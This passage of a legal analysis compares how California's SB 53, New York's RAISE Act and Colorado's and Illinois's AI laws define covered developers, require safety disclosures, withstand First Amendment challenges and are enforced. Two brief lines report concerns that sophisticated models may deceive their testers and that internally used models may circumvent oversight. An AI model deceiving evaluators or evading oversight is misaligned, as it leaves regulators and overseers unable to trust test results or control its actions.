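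The main duties fell on "large developers", which the act also defined by their spending. A company qualified, regardless of revenue, once it had spent over $100 million in total on compute for its frontier models, including over $5 million on at least one of them.

Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to veto New York's RAISE Act or replace its whole text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). She and the sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, compromised by adopting California's coverage rules. The amended act uses California's revenue threshold and counts computing power used for further training of an existing model through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It has no cost test and does not mention distilled models.

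New York's act has two limits on coverage of its own. It exempts Empire AI, a public-private research partnership, and accredited colleges engaged in academic research. It also applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. MultiState considers the two versions equivalent in practice because both cover the most advanced developers. That is probably right for the largest companies, but the two tests can treat a middle-sized developer very differently.

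### One large model and one small one

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose language model. It uses 7 × 10^25 operations for pre-training, the long first stage in which the model learns from text, and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces behavior that scores well. The total is 1.1 × 10^26 operations, and the company had $300 million in revenue last year. A second company sells a small model that only scores résumés, trained with 10^20 operations.

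| Law | Language model | Résumé model |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Frontier model; its developer is a frontier developer, but not a large one | Outside the act |
| RAISE Act, first text | Covered with full duties, if reinforcement learning counts and compute cost over $100 million | Outside the act |
| Colorado's 2024 act | Covered only if someone uses it for consequential decisions | High-risk when an employer uses it to choose staff |
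| EU AI Act | Presumed to pose systemic risk | High-risk because of its use in hiring |

Pre-training alone leaves the language model below SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations. Its total exceeds the threshold after reinforcement learning, because the act counts later training as well as the original run. The company became a frontier developer on the first day of training if it planned both stages from the start, or when it decided on the second stage if that came later.

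With $300 million in revenue, the company is not a large frontier developer under the act. It must publish a short transparency report and report critical safety incidents, but it doesn't need a frontier AI framework, and the act's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. The earlier draft's $100 million threshold would have made it a large developer. It would be a large frontier developer today if a parent company with $250 million of separate revenue controlled it, because the act adds affiliates' revenue together.

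The original RAISE text is harder to apply. Cooley describes the explicit counting of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as a feature of the amended version, so a lawyer could have argued that the original counted only the 7 × 10^25 operations of pre-training. If all 1.1 × 10^26 operations counted, coverage would depend on price, because the total passes $100 million only if the company pays more than about 91 cents per 10^18 operations. A company with newer chips or a cheaper cloud contract could train an identical model without being covered.

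If the cost passed $100 million, the company would have had to follow the bill's strictest rules, which included a ban on deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", defined as 100 or more deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. The switch from spending to revenue would have moved this company from the most heavily regulated group to the least.

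Coverage under Colorado's 2024 act did not depend on computing operations or revenue. The language model would have fallen under the exemption for question-answering tools if it was offered as a general chatbot with a suitable usage policy. If a bank had used it to help choose borrowers, the bank would have been a deployer of a high-risk system, and the company might have had duties as its developer. The replacement law is more explicit, excluding a general-purpose language model only if nobody has specifically configured or marketed it for consequential decisions and its usage policy forbids that use.

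The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The language model passes that threshold a seventh of the way through pre-training. The presumption applies regardless of the company's revenue.

The résumé model is a million times below SB 53's computing threshold, and it isn't a foundation model because it performs a single task. Its developer's revenue wouldn't matter, even at $2 billion, because SB 53 considers revenue only for companies that have already passed the computing threshold. The model was a typical example of what Colorado's earlier law covered, because its score comes from an AI system, assists the employer and can change who gets an interview. The replacement law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), also covers the model if the score materially influences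 hiring, and it defines "consumer" to include job applicants who live in the state.

A company can also fall under both kinds of law for the same model. If the first company marketed its language model as a hiring tool in Colorado, it would have to give employers there documentation and publish a transparency report in California.

### What the thresholds leave out

Distilled models are the clearest gap in coverage, because New York's legislators covered them and then agreed to remove that coverage. Bogen lists them among the models that SB 53 may miss. Newsom had warned in his veto message that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the largest ones or more so. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that further legislation may then be necessary.

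SB 53 reaches some smaller models indirectly. Its whistleblower chapter defines catastrophic risk in terms of all foundation models, so a frontier developer's employee who works on these risks can report a danger from a distilled model below the threshold. The act also encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving such models. But a company that has only ever trained distilled models is not a frontier developer, so neither provision applies to it.

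Specialised biological models fall into a second gap. The federal scheme had a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA, because someone could use such a model to design a pathogen even if it had no general abilities. SB 53 repeats the general threshold but leaves out the biological one. Adding it would probably have meant changing the act's definition as well, since a model that produces only genetic sequences would probably not meet the requirement of general output. The drafters may have left it out on purpose to keep the act narrow.

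SB 53's wording on fine-tuning could allow a frontier model to exist without a frontier developer. Suppose one company trains an open model with 9 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights, and a second company fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10^25. The combined total is 1.1 × 10^26, above the 10^26 threshold, so the result appears to be a frontier model. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold, and on a literal reading neither company qualifies. A court could instead count the first company's operations toward the second company's total. Cooley advises companies that substantially modify frontier models to check whether New York's law, which counts computing power the same way, covers them.

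SB 1047 had a separate rule for this situation, under which anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations produced a new covered model and became its developer. The rule made clear whose operations counted, but it wouldn't have covered the second company either, because the model it started from was below the threshold and it used too few operations of its own.

Another objection is that the threshold may not count inference compute, the computing power a model uses to answer a question. Many recent models reason at length before they answer, and more computing power at that stage can improve the result. Bogen finds it unclear whether SB 53 counts inference compute. The law's wording suggests that it does not, since it lists the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications", and answering a question does not modify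 the model. A developer could therefore keep a model's training just under 10^26 operations and make up some of the difference with more computing power when the model runs.

SB 53 improves on most earlier definitions by also counting computing power used after initial training. Bogen notes that those definitions typically counted only initial training, although much recent progress has come from later stages. Reinforcement learning consists largely of running the model and scoring its attempts, so the act already counts a good deal of the computing power developers use to run models in order to improve them.

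Several small models working together may also do things that none of them can do alone, and Bogen doubts that the definition covers such ensembles. The act doesn't address this because it counts the operations behind each model separately. A rule that added up the operations behind every model in a product would cover many harmless products, and it would be hard to define where a product ends. This seems the hardest gap in the computing threshold to close by redrafting.

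A revenue threshold can miss well-funded developers. A start-up could raise billions of dollars from investors, train a model with 10^27 operations and earn almost nothing in its first year. SB 53 would treat it as an ordinary frontier developer. The upper tier's stated purpose is to cover "well-resourced" developers, but revenue is a poor measure of resources for a company funded by investors. New York's original spending test would have covered this start-up. Supporters of revenue tests say they protect young firms from paperwork, and the affiliate rule stops a rich parent company from avoiding the upper tier through a subsidiary, but neither point addresses an independent start-up with a great deal of capital and a very large model.

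Revenue is a more practical threshold than spending in one respect, because a company knows on 1 January what it earned in the preceding year, while the final cost of a training run may be uncertain until it ends. SB 53 requires the yearly review of its thresholds to consider whether a company can tell in advance that it will be covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the result.

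Those criteria are also the best defence of counting operations. Computing power is planned and paid for by the developer, whereas tests of what a model can do, which the federal definition relied on, are possible only after the developer has spent the money and created the risk. Stan Adams, who wrote the handbook's entry on the EU's guidelines, adds that developers may test poorly and that sophisticated models may learn to deceive their testers. Counting operations is weakest on verification, because outsiders mostly have to rely on the developer's own count.

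*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a working paper by Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues published by the Institute for Law and AI in September 2024, addresses this drafting problem. Singh cites it when contrasting the EU's broad scope and pre-release rules with the narrower American focus on security. On that view, the right threshold depends on the law's purpose. A rule that only requires companies to publish information can tolerate more mistakes in borderline cases than one that forbids a release, which partly excuses the imprecision in SB 53.

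A fixed compute threshold will become less selective over time. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites a projection that some models in 2026 would use about 100 times as much training compute as in 2023, rising to 10,000 times by 2030. More companies will pass 10^26 operations each year, including some well behind the frontier. As training becomes more efficient, developers will also need fewer operations to reach a given level of ability, so dangerous models may appear below the threshold. If the figure doesn't change, the $500 million revenue threshold will increasingly determine which companies face the heavier requirements.

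## Disclosure duties

SB 53 regulates covered companies mainly by making them publish information, and it doesn't require licences or ban any models. California and Colorado had each written disclosure duties for AI developers the year before, and some of the largest AI companies had been publishing safety documents voluntarily since 2023. SB 53's drafters could therefore borrow from those laws, the companies' documents, or both.

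### What each law requires

California's training-data law, Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) of 2024, covers anyone who develops generative AI that is publicly available to Californians, whatever the company's size. The developer must post a high-level summary of its training datasets on its website. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) lists the twelve topics the summary must address, including the datasets' sources or owners, whether they contain copyrighted works or personal information, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and when it collected the data. An illustrator who wonders whether the chatbot Grok was trained on her drawings might find a dataset's source and collection period, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works, as *Can California force AI companies to reveal their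 training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains.

Colorado's 2024 act, which the legislature repealed before it took effect, directed most of its disclosures at business customers. Developers would have had to give deployers documentation of a system's intended uses, known harmful uses, limitations and training data, and of their measures against discrimination. They would also have had to post a short public statement on how they managed the risk of discrimination. Deployers would have had to write impact assessments and give them to the Attorney General on demand, but not publish them.

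Under SB 53, only large frontier developers must publish a frontier AI framework, which describes how they manage catastrophic risk in general. All frontier developers must publish transparency reports, each covering one model, but large developers must include more in them.

| | AB 2013 | Colorado's 2024 act | SB 53's framework | SB 53's transparency report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | Public | Mainly deployers, with a short public statement | Public | Public |
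| Timing | Before each public release or substantial modification | Impact assessments yearly and within 90 days of a substantial modification | Yearly review; material changes published within 30 days | Before or at deployment of a new or substantially modified model |
| Subject | Training data | Uses, limitations, data and discrimination | Catastrophic risk, under ten headings | Basic facts about the model; for large developers, also risk assessments |
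| Trade secrets | No exemption | Developers may withhold them | Developers may redact them, with an explanation | Same as the framework |

Suppose a large developer finishes a frontier model, uses it only for its own research for four months, and then opens it to the public as a chatbot. During those four months, the developer does not have to publish a report on the model. However, its published framework must already explain how it manages risk from internal use, and it must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of that risk every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. When the chatbot opens, the developer must publish both the SB 53 transparency report and the AB 2013 summary. If it had first offered the model to a single outside company as a customer, the SB 53 report would have been due then, unless the main purpose was to develop or evaluate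 the model.

### Which parts look inherited

Like AB 2013, SB 53's transparency report requirement makes developers publish a document on their own websites, and a new one for each new release or substantial modification. The similarity is probably deliberate, since the Legislative Counsel's digest of SB 53 mentions this publication trigger when it summarises AB 2013. But California law already required some online notices. The California Online Privacy Protection Act of 2003 made commercial websites that collect personal information post a privacy policy conspicuously.

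SB 53 reuses AB 2013's trigger, substantial modification, but not its definition. AB 2013 defines a substantial modification as a new version, release or other update that materially changes a system's functionality or performance, and the definition mentions retraining and fine-tuning. SB 53 leaves each large developer to decide what counts under its own framework. A company could therefore reasonably conclude that an update doesn't require a new safety report under SB 53, even if it plainly requires a new training-data summary under AB 2013.

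The report's basic contents also have precedents. It must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use, along with the developer's website and a way to contact it. Colorado's act required developers to document intended and inappropriate uses so that deployers could avoid misusing the system. In SB 53 the same information has a less specific purpose, because the act gives customers no duties that depend on it.

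The newer disclosures concern catastrophic risk. A large developer must describe in its framework the thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose such a risk, the mitigations it applies, and its use of third parties to test both. It must also cover the security of unreleased model weights and the risk that a model used internally will circumvent oversight. The transparency report summarises the risk assessments for the particular model, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved.

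Colorado's act had weaker versions of some of these duties. It would have required deployers to have a risk management program and developers to publish how they managed discrimination risk. It had no equivalent of a capability threshold and didn't need one for discrimination. A hiring tool causes harm one decision at a time, so an employer can measure error rates and correct them. A developer worried about biological weapons, however, has to decide in advance what level of ability would be too dangerous to release without further safeguards.

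### What companies were already publishing

The idea of publishing a safety framework came from the companies. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind published a similar document the next spring. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish frameworks setting out thresholds for severe risks and how they would keep their models within them. SB 53's list of topics is much closer to these documents than to any law on present harms.

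The act draws explicitly on industry practice. It cites the companies' voluntary frameworks in its findings and requires each company to explain in its framework how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". It also accepts a system card or model card in place of a separate transparency report, and encourages disclosures that match or exceed industry practice.

A system card describes a new model's tests, results and safeguards. It grew out of the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They wanted developers to state a model's intended uses and report how well it worked for different groups of people, for example by race or gender. The "intended uses" line in SB 53 may therefore owe something to worries about present harms, through a practice that researchers spread among companies rather than through a statute.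 Colorado's drafters drew on the same practice when they named model cards as one way for developers to pass information to deployers.

Most of the substance of SB 53's framework and risk summaries therefore comes from company practice, while the law sets the publication schedule and the legal consequences. In AB 2013, by contrast, the legislature chose twelve topics, and a company must address all of them even if it had never published such information before.

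Building on company practice made the duty easier to accept, but it also left room for vague commitments. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it sets thresholds, but doesn't say what they should be. A framework that promises not to release a model above a specified level of biological ability without specified safeguards complies with the act. A framework that only promises to weigh such abilities carefully very likely complies too, provided that it covers every required heading. Readers can compare the two documents, but these provisions don't let the state reject the vaguer one as too weak.

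### What makes the disclosures enforceable

AB 2013 has no enforcement clause. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* explains that the law is enforced through California's Unfair Competition Law, a general statute against unlawful or unfair business practices. The firm adds that OpenAI and Anthropic have posted disclosures. SB 53 has its own penalties and three other rules that determine whether a published document binds the company that wrote it.

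The most familiar of these is SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements. It applies to every frontier developer's statements about catastrophic risk, and to a large developer's statements about whether it follows its framework. California's False Advertising Law has long prohibited statements that a business knows, or with reasonable care should know, are untrue or misleading. SB 53 reaches a similar standard by exempting statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A more recent model is Assembly Bill 587 (AB 587) of 2022, which made social media companies report on their content moderation. It penalised material omissions and misrepresentations, and courts had to consider whether the company had tried in good faith to comply when they set the penalty. Good faith could therefore reduce the penalty under AB 587, whereas SB 53's exemption removes liability altogether.

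SB 53's ban on false or misleading statements also covers statements made outside the documents that the act requires. For example, a company could be in breach if an executive told a journalist that its model cannot help anyone build a chemical weapon, despite knowing that internal tests suggest otherwise.

The duty to comply with one's own framework also has a clear precedent in privacy law. Under the 2003 privacy act, a website operator breaks the law if it fails to follow its posted policy, either knowingly and willfully or negligently and materially. The Federal Trade Commission has similarly used its general power over deceptive practices to treat broken privacy promises as deception. SB 1047 is a closer precedent, since it would have required developers to carry out their safety protocols as written. SB 53 applies the principle to a promise that the law requires companies to make,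 though they still choose its terms.

Privacy law also shows that a company liable for breaking specific promises has a reason to make vague ones, or to revise its promises when they become inconvenient. SB 53 lets a large developer weaken its framework, but the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Critics can then object, but the law doesn't require the company to wait for objections, or even to publish the new version before it starts following it.

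Developers may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, which limits how much outsiders can check. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. Colorado's act had a simpler exemption for developers' trade secrets, and it required deployers who withheld information from a consumer to give a reason. SB 1047 is again the likelier source of these rules, because it also combined a published, redacted protocol with a duty to keep the unredacted version.

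### How courts have treated earlier disclosure laws

The First Amendment limits a government's power to compel speech as well as to forbid it. Courts apply strict scrutiny to most compelled speech, which means that the state must prove that its law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Laws rarely survive this. Courts apply the more lenient intermediate scrutiny to commercial speech, which at its core proposes a transaction, and a test close to reasonableness to commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial. A disclosure law's chance of being upheld therefore depends heavily on whether a court treats the disclosure as commercial speech.

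California's AB 587 required large social media companies to report twice a year on whether and how their terms of service defined six categories of content, such as hate speech and disinformation, and what they did about that content. A district court upheld the requirement as factual reporting, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, reversed in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). It held that the category reports probably compelled non-commercial speech because a company had to give its views on contested political subjects in terms chosen by the state. California didn't try to argue that the provisions could survive strict scrutiny.

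The ruling left much of the law in place. X's appeal did not challenge the duty to post its terms of service. The court expressly declined to decide whether the state could require a company to submit those terms and describe how it enforced them, without reference to particular categories. It also said that a platform's existing policies may be commercial speech, but that its opinions about those policies and its reasons for them are different in kind. The parties settled in February 2025, and California gave up enforcing the category provisions.

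The same court had ruled against California a few weeks earlier in *NetChoice v. Bonta*. AEI, a Washington think tank, says that ruling blocked a requirement that online platforms write detailed reports on assessing and mitigating the risk of exposing children to harmful but lawful content.

Later decisions have been more favorable to disclosure laws. Oregon requires drug manufacturers to report information about their prices, and in *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025) the Ninth Circuit rejected the industry's claim that this requirement takes its trade secrets without compensation. The court also treated the reports as commercial speech and upheld the requirement under intermediate scrutiny, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*. Judge Bea dissented on the speech question.

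The drugmakers have petitioned the Supreme Court to decide whether a reporting rule deserves intermediate scrutiny simply because it corrects "information asymmetries" about a specific product (SCOTUSblog, *PhRMA v. O’Day*). In June 2026 the justices asked the federal government whether they should take the case (Moreno 2026, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*).

xAI, the company behind Grok, asked a federal court to stop the Attorney General from enforcing AB 2013, and Judge Jesus Bernal refused in March 2026. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, he accepted that xAI had standing because it had complied only partly on 30 December 2025 and the state had not ruled out enforcement. But he found xAI's argument that the law would take its trade secrets too abstract. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California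 AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint about the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

Judge Bernal held that AB 2013 probably compels only commercial speech, since it gives people information they need to choose between AI models. xAI had argued that the state wanted to expose biased data and thereby influence its models' output. The judge found no such aim in the statute and traced the language about bias to a labor federation that had supported the bill.

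His reasoning is in tension with *X Corp.*, in which the Ninth Circuit rejected the idea that speech becomes commercial because it might help a consumer decide whether to use a platform. The judges noted that this idea would let a state make companies disclose their managers' political affiliations. AB 2013's topics are much closer to the product, and the later drug-pricing decision helps the state. xAI appealed, and the Knight Institute, which works on free speech, filed a brief in favor of transparency (Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026)). At the hearing on 18 November 2026, the appeals judges appeared skeptical of xAI's case (Atkins's *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (2026)). They had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI.

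Nine days before that hearing, the same court reached a split decision on California's climate disclosure laws. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that large companies must still report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. The court found that two other duties probably violate the First Amendment. Companies would have had to report emissions by their suppliers and customers, and SB 261 would have required those with more than $500 million in revenue, the same threshold as in SB 53, to publish reports on climate-related financial risk. The judges considered data on a company's own emissions factual and commercial, but objected that the risk reports required predictive, subjective and potentially ideological judgments, according to the National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate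 Disclosure Laws*. The ruling is preliminary, and further review is possible.

### How the rulings would apply to SB 53

The basic contents of the transparency report look safe because a model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions are facts about a product, as are the dataset details in AB 2013. The extent of outside evaluators' role in testing is also factual, though disclosing it may embarrass a company that used none.

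The summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments are more exposed, because they have a lot in common with the risk reports in SB 261. A statement that a model answered 40% of a set of virology questions correctly is a test result. A statement that the model poses no material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths is a forecast, and it uses the state's definition of the harm. Each of those features has counted against a law, prediction in the climate case and state-prescribed terms in *X Corp.*

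California would have good replies. The summaries concern a particular product, which makes them more like drug prices than a company's general views on climate. Whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent is also a less partisan question than what counts as hate speech. The judges in *X Corp.* noted that platforms had no economic motive to produce the category reports, whereas AI companies already publish system cards when they launch models, presumably in part to reassure customers. If a court did apply strict scrutiny, preventing mass death is about as compelling an interest as a state can claim. It would be harder to show that publication is necessary, since under SB 53 itself companies send their summaries about internal use to the state in confidence.

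Those confidential summaries could also be challenged. The reports on risks to children that the court blocked in *NetChoice* were confidential too under California's statute. Confidentiality removes any public pressure on a company to change its views, but the company must still write the assessment and give it to the government.

The framework is harder to classify. A description of existing security practices resembles the policies that *X Corp.* said may be commercial speech, but SB 53 also requires a large developer without a framework to write one. Its duty to define thresholds resembles AB 587's questions about definitions, and it requires developers to justify material changes. The drug-pricing case offers some support for compelling reasons, because the manufacturers objected that Oregon forced them to justify their prices and lost. But a framework describes a company, not a single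 product. Judge Bennett, who sat on the *X Corp.* panel, wrote in a partial dissent from the climate ruling that company-level information doesn't become commercial merely because investors find it useful. If the Supreme Court adopted that view, the framework would be more vulnerable to a legal challenge than the transparency report.

The compelled-speech cases have little bearing on the ban on false statements, because the ban does not compel anyone to speak. But the ban is broad, and it could raise a different free-speech problem if the state used it against an executive for something they said in a political debate about AI risk. The duty to follow the framework regulates conduct, so a challenge to it would probably succeed only if a challenge to the duty to publish a framework also succeeded.

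Trade-secret claims should be weaker against SB 53 than against AB 2013. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets, so they will struggle to argue that California has taken those secrets. Redaction weakens the speech claim less, because a company's opinion about how dangerous its model is will seldom be a trade secret.

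## Enforcement offices, auditors and whistleblower rules

California, New York and Illinois all require a large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes. That duty matters only if someone can detect a breach and act on it. One example can test whether that is possible in each state.

A large developer's framework might promise that an outside laboratory will test each new model for its ability to help with biological weapons before staff use the model extensively. If the laboratory has no free slots, the company might skip the test and put the model to work on its own research. The company would then have broken its framework, but if nobody was hurt, it would have no critical safety incident to report.

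### One broken promise in each state

The table lists who could act on the breach and the maximum penalty. Colorado's 2024 act did not require a published framework, so its row shows the general penalty.

| Law | Who can sue | Maximum civil penalty | Private suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Attorney General only | $1 million per violation | No claims for penalties; other suits not expressly barred |
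| Amended RAISE Act | Attorney General | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | The act creates no right to sue |
| SB 315 | Attorney General only | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | The act creates no right to sue |
| Colorado's 2024 act | Attorney General only | $20,000 per violation | The act created no right to sue |

California has no routine way to find out about the skipped test. The company sends the Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use, but a skipped test produces no results to summarize. An official could notice the missing test by comparing the summaries with the framework, but SB 53 doesn't require that comparison or give the office power to demand records.

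The Attorney General may never see the summaries either. The act's text in GovBuddy lets the office pass incident reports and employees' reports to other agencies, but that clause doesn't mention the summaries. Another clause restricts access to people with a specific need to know. If the company later releases the model, its transparency report must state how far outside evaluators took part, which might alert a careful reader. Until then, the Attorney General depends on a tip from an employee.

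Once the Attorney General has a tip, he can use his existing power under California's Government Code to subpoena documents and witnesses before he files a suit. SB 53 adds nothing to that power. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation. For a company just above the $500 million revenue line, the maximum for each violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The act doesn't define how to count violations, so he could argue that each untested model is a separate violation.

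New York's law, which takes effect in 2027, makes the breach somewhat easier to find. Under New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the same summaries go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which must consider sending them to the Attorney General. A developer that wants a schedule other than quarterly needs the office's agreement, whereas in California it only has to announce a reasonable one. New York's law is also easier to enforce because the framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic, while California requires a description of how the company "approaches" it. The maximum penalties are far lower than in the version passed in 2025, which set them at $10 million and $30 million, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026).

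Illinois is the only one of the three states likely to discover the breach without help from an employee. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes a yearly compliance audit, and an auditor who compared the framework with the company's records would find no report from the laboratory. But the audits don't begin until 2028, so for the first year Illinois will be in much the same position as California.

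SB 53 may leave room for private suits in California. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that New York and Illinois expressly rule out a private right of action, while SB 53 only reserves civil penalties to the Attorney General. A customer who lost money might therefore sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, through which the state's training-data law can be enforced. SB 53 preserves remedies under existing law, which helps that argument, but the customer would struggle to show that a skipped internal test caused the loss.

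### What the Attorneys General bring, and what they lack

Colorado's 2024 AI act reused the state Attorney General's existing powers more fully than California's SB 53 did. It made a violation an unfair trade practice under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, which already provided for investigations, lawsuits and penalties. It also let the Attorney General demand impact assessments and other documents without first suspecting a breach, while SB 53 gives California's Attorney General no similar power.

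SB 53 keeps the same kind of enforcer as Colorado's AI act but does not count violations the same way. Colorado's consumer statute counts a separate violation for each consumer or transaction, so an employer that ran 500 job applicants through a hiring tool in breach of the act could have faced up to $10 million. That method doesn't work for a skipped biology test, which involves no consumers. SB 53 has a separate penalty clause with a high maximum and no reference to consumers, which suits frontier AI better.

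An Attorney General's office is well equipped to prove a clear breach, because its lawyers can use emails and contracts to show that a company promised a test and didn't run it. It is much less well equipped when the company ran a test too weak to reveal what the model could do. Someone then has to judge whether the questions were hard enough, whether the testers tried hard enough to get past the model's refusals, and whether the result met the company's own threshold. The office can hire expert witnesses, as it would in a case about a defective drug, but only after it has grounds for suspicion.

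None of the three states gave this work to an existing body of AI specialists comparable to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53 assigned new tasks to existing agencies and, according to its digest, appropriated no money, though the legislature can still fund staff through the yearly budget. According to a handout from Carahsoft, a vendor that sells technology to governments and has an interest in such spending, Illinois's emergency management agency has to build capacity to handle the technical material it will receive.

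### Why New York used a financial regulator

New York's original act would have made the Attorney General the main overseer. Developers would have published a redacted safety protocol, and the Attorney General could have obtained the full version, according to MultiState. The amendments instead send confidential reports to the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers.

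The new article contains no explanation of that choice, so the reasons have to be inferred. The department already does several things the legislature wanted for AI. It keeps registers of the companies it oversees, charges them for the cost of supervision, and writes detailed rules, including a 2017 regulation on cybersecurity. It also took on an unfamiliar technology when it began licensing virtual-currency businesses in 2015. Politics may also have mattered, because the governor appoints the department's superintendent, while voters elect the Attorney General. The amendments Hochul negotiated therefore moved the information to an agency under her control.

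The act gives the new office similar tools. Under section 1428 (Public.law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*), a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. It must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the details change or the model changes hands. The statement lists the company, its offices and three contacts. A privately held developer must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it, or did in the previous five years, while a publicly traded one lists only owners of 50% or more. The office publishes a list of the companies that have filed.

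The filing requirement resembles a license, but section 1428 gives the office no power to reject a filing because a model is dangerous. The office can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file or leaves false information uncorrected. A year's delay would cost $365,000, less than 0.1% of revenue for any company large enough to have to file.

The wording of Section 1428 suggests that the drafters adapted an existing registration law. It refers to interests in "such owner" and to ownership "at the time of registration", although the act calls the company a developer and the filing a disclosure statement. Those terms would make sense in a law that registered owners, and a drafter probably missed them. The text doesn't identify the earlier law.

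Large developers must also fund the office through pro rata assessments, but the act doesn't specify how to calculate each developer's share. If the office cost $6 million a year and six developers paid equally, each would owe $1 million, equal to the maximum penalty for a first violation. This funding arrangement lets New York pay for specialists without having to find money in the state budget each year. It also makes the office financially dependent on a handful of companies, although they have to pay whether or not they like its decisions.

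New York's most important addition is probably the power to make rules. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the office can impose additional reporting or publication requirements, including for information after an incident. California's Office of Emergency Services can adopt regulations only to accept federal reporting standards in place of the state's. If developers' summaries are too vague, New York's office could require more detail, while California's legislature would have to pass another law.

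Illinois appears to have copied the registration scheme without the financial regulator. Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill* describes amendments that would require disclosure statements and proportional fees. The Carahsoft handout lists disclosure statements among the documents that the emergency management agency will receive.

### SB 53 and general whistleblower law

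In California the skipped test will probably be discovered only if an employee reports it, so protection against retaliation matters more there than in Illinois. SB 53 adds a chapter to the Labor Code, which already protected employees of every kind of business. The table compares the new chapter with the existing protections.

| | General law (sections 1102.5 to 1102.7) | SB 53's chapter (sections 1107 to 1107.2) |
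|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Any employee | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents |
| What they can report | A violation of a statute, rule or regulation | A violation of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk |
| Who can receive the report | Any government or law enforcement agency, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to investigate | The Attorney General, a federal authority, a supervisor, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate |
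| Burden of proof | Shifts to the employer once the employee shows a contributing factor | The same rule |
| Court orders | Temporary relief while the case continues | The same rule |
| Hotline | Run by the Attorney General | The same hotline |
| Internal channel | Not required | Anonymous channel at large developers |

The burden-of-proof rule copies section 1102.6 almost word for word. An employee who loses her job after reporting the skipped test must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then meet a higher standard, proving by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. A plausible claim that it was reorganizing may not be enough.

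SB 53 repeats a mistake from section 1102.6. Both provisions refer to an activity "proscribed" by the section as the contributing factor, when they evidently mean the reporting that the section protects. Courts have had no trouble understanding the older version. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), the California Supreme Court held that section 1102.6 sets the test and that employees don't also have to prove that the employer's stated reason was a pretext. Because SB 53 uses the same words, a court will very likely read them in the same way.

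SB 53 takes its rules on court orders from sections 1102.61 and 1102.62, which California added in 2017. Under both the old and new rules, a judge can order temporary relief, such as reinstatement, if there is reasonable cause to believe the employer broke the law. The judge must also consider whether the retaliation would discourage other employees from speaking up, and the order stays in force during an appeal. SB 53 also keeps a reference to section 98.74, which concerns reviews of citations that the state's Labor Commissioner issues for retaliation, although the new chapter doesn't otherwise mention the commissioner.

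SB 53 extends an existing hotline by cross-referencing Section 1102.7 instead of copying its text. That section required the Attorney General to run a hotline for reports of legal violations and to refer the calls to the appropriate authority. SB 53 opens the hotline to reports of catastrophic risk. California did not need to set up a new channel, but the people who answer the calls will need a way to tell a serious warning about a model from a workplace grievance.

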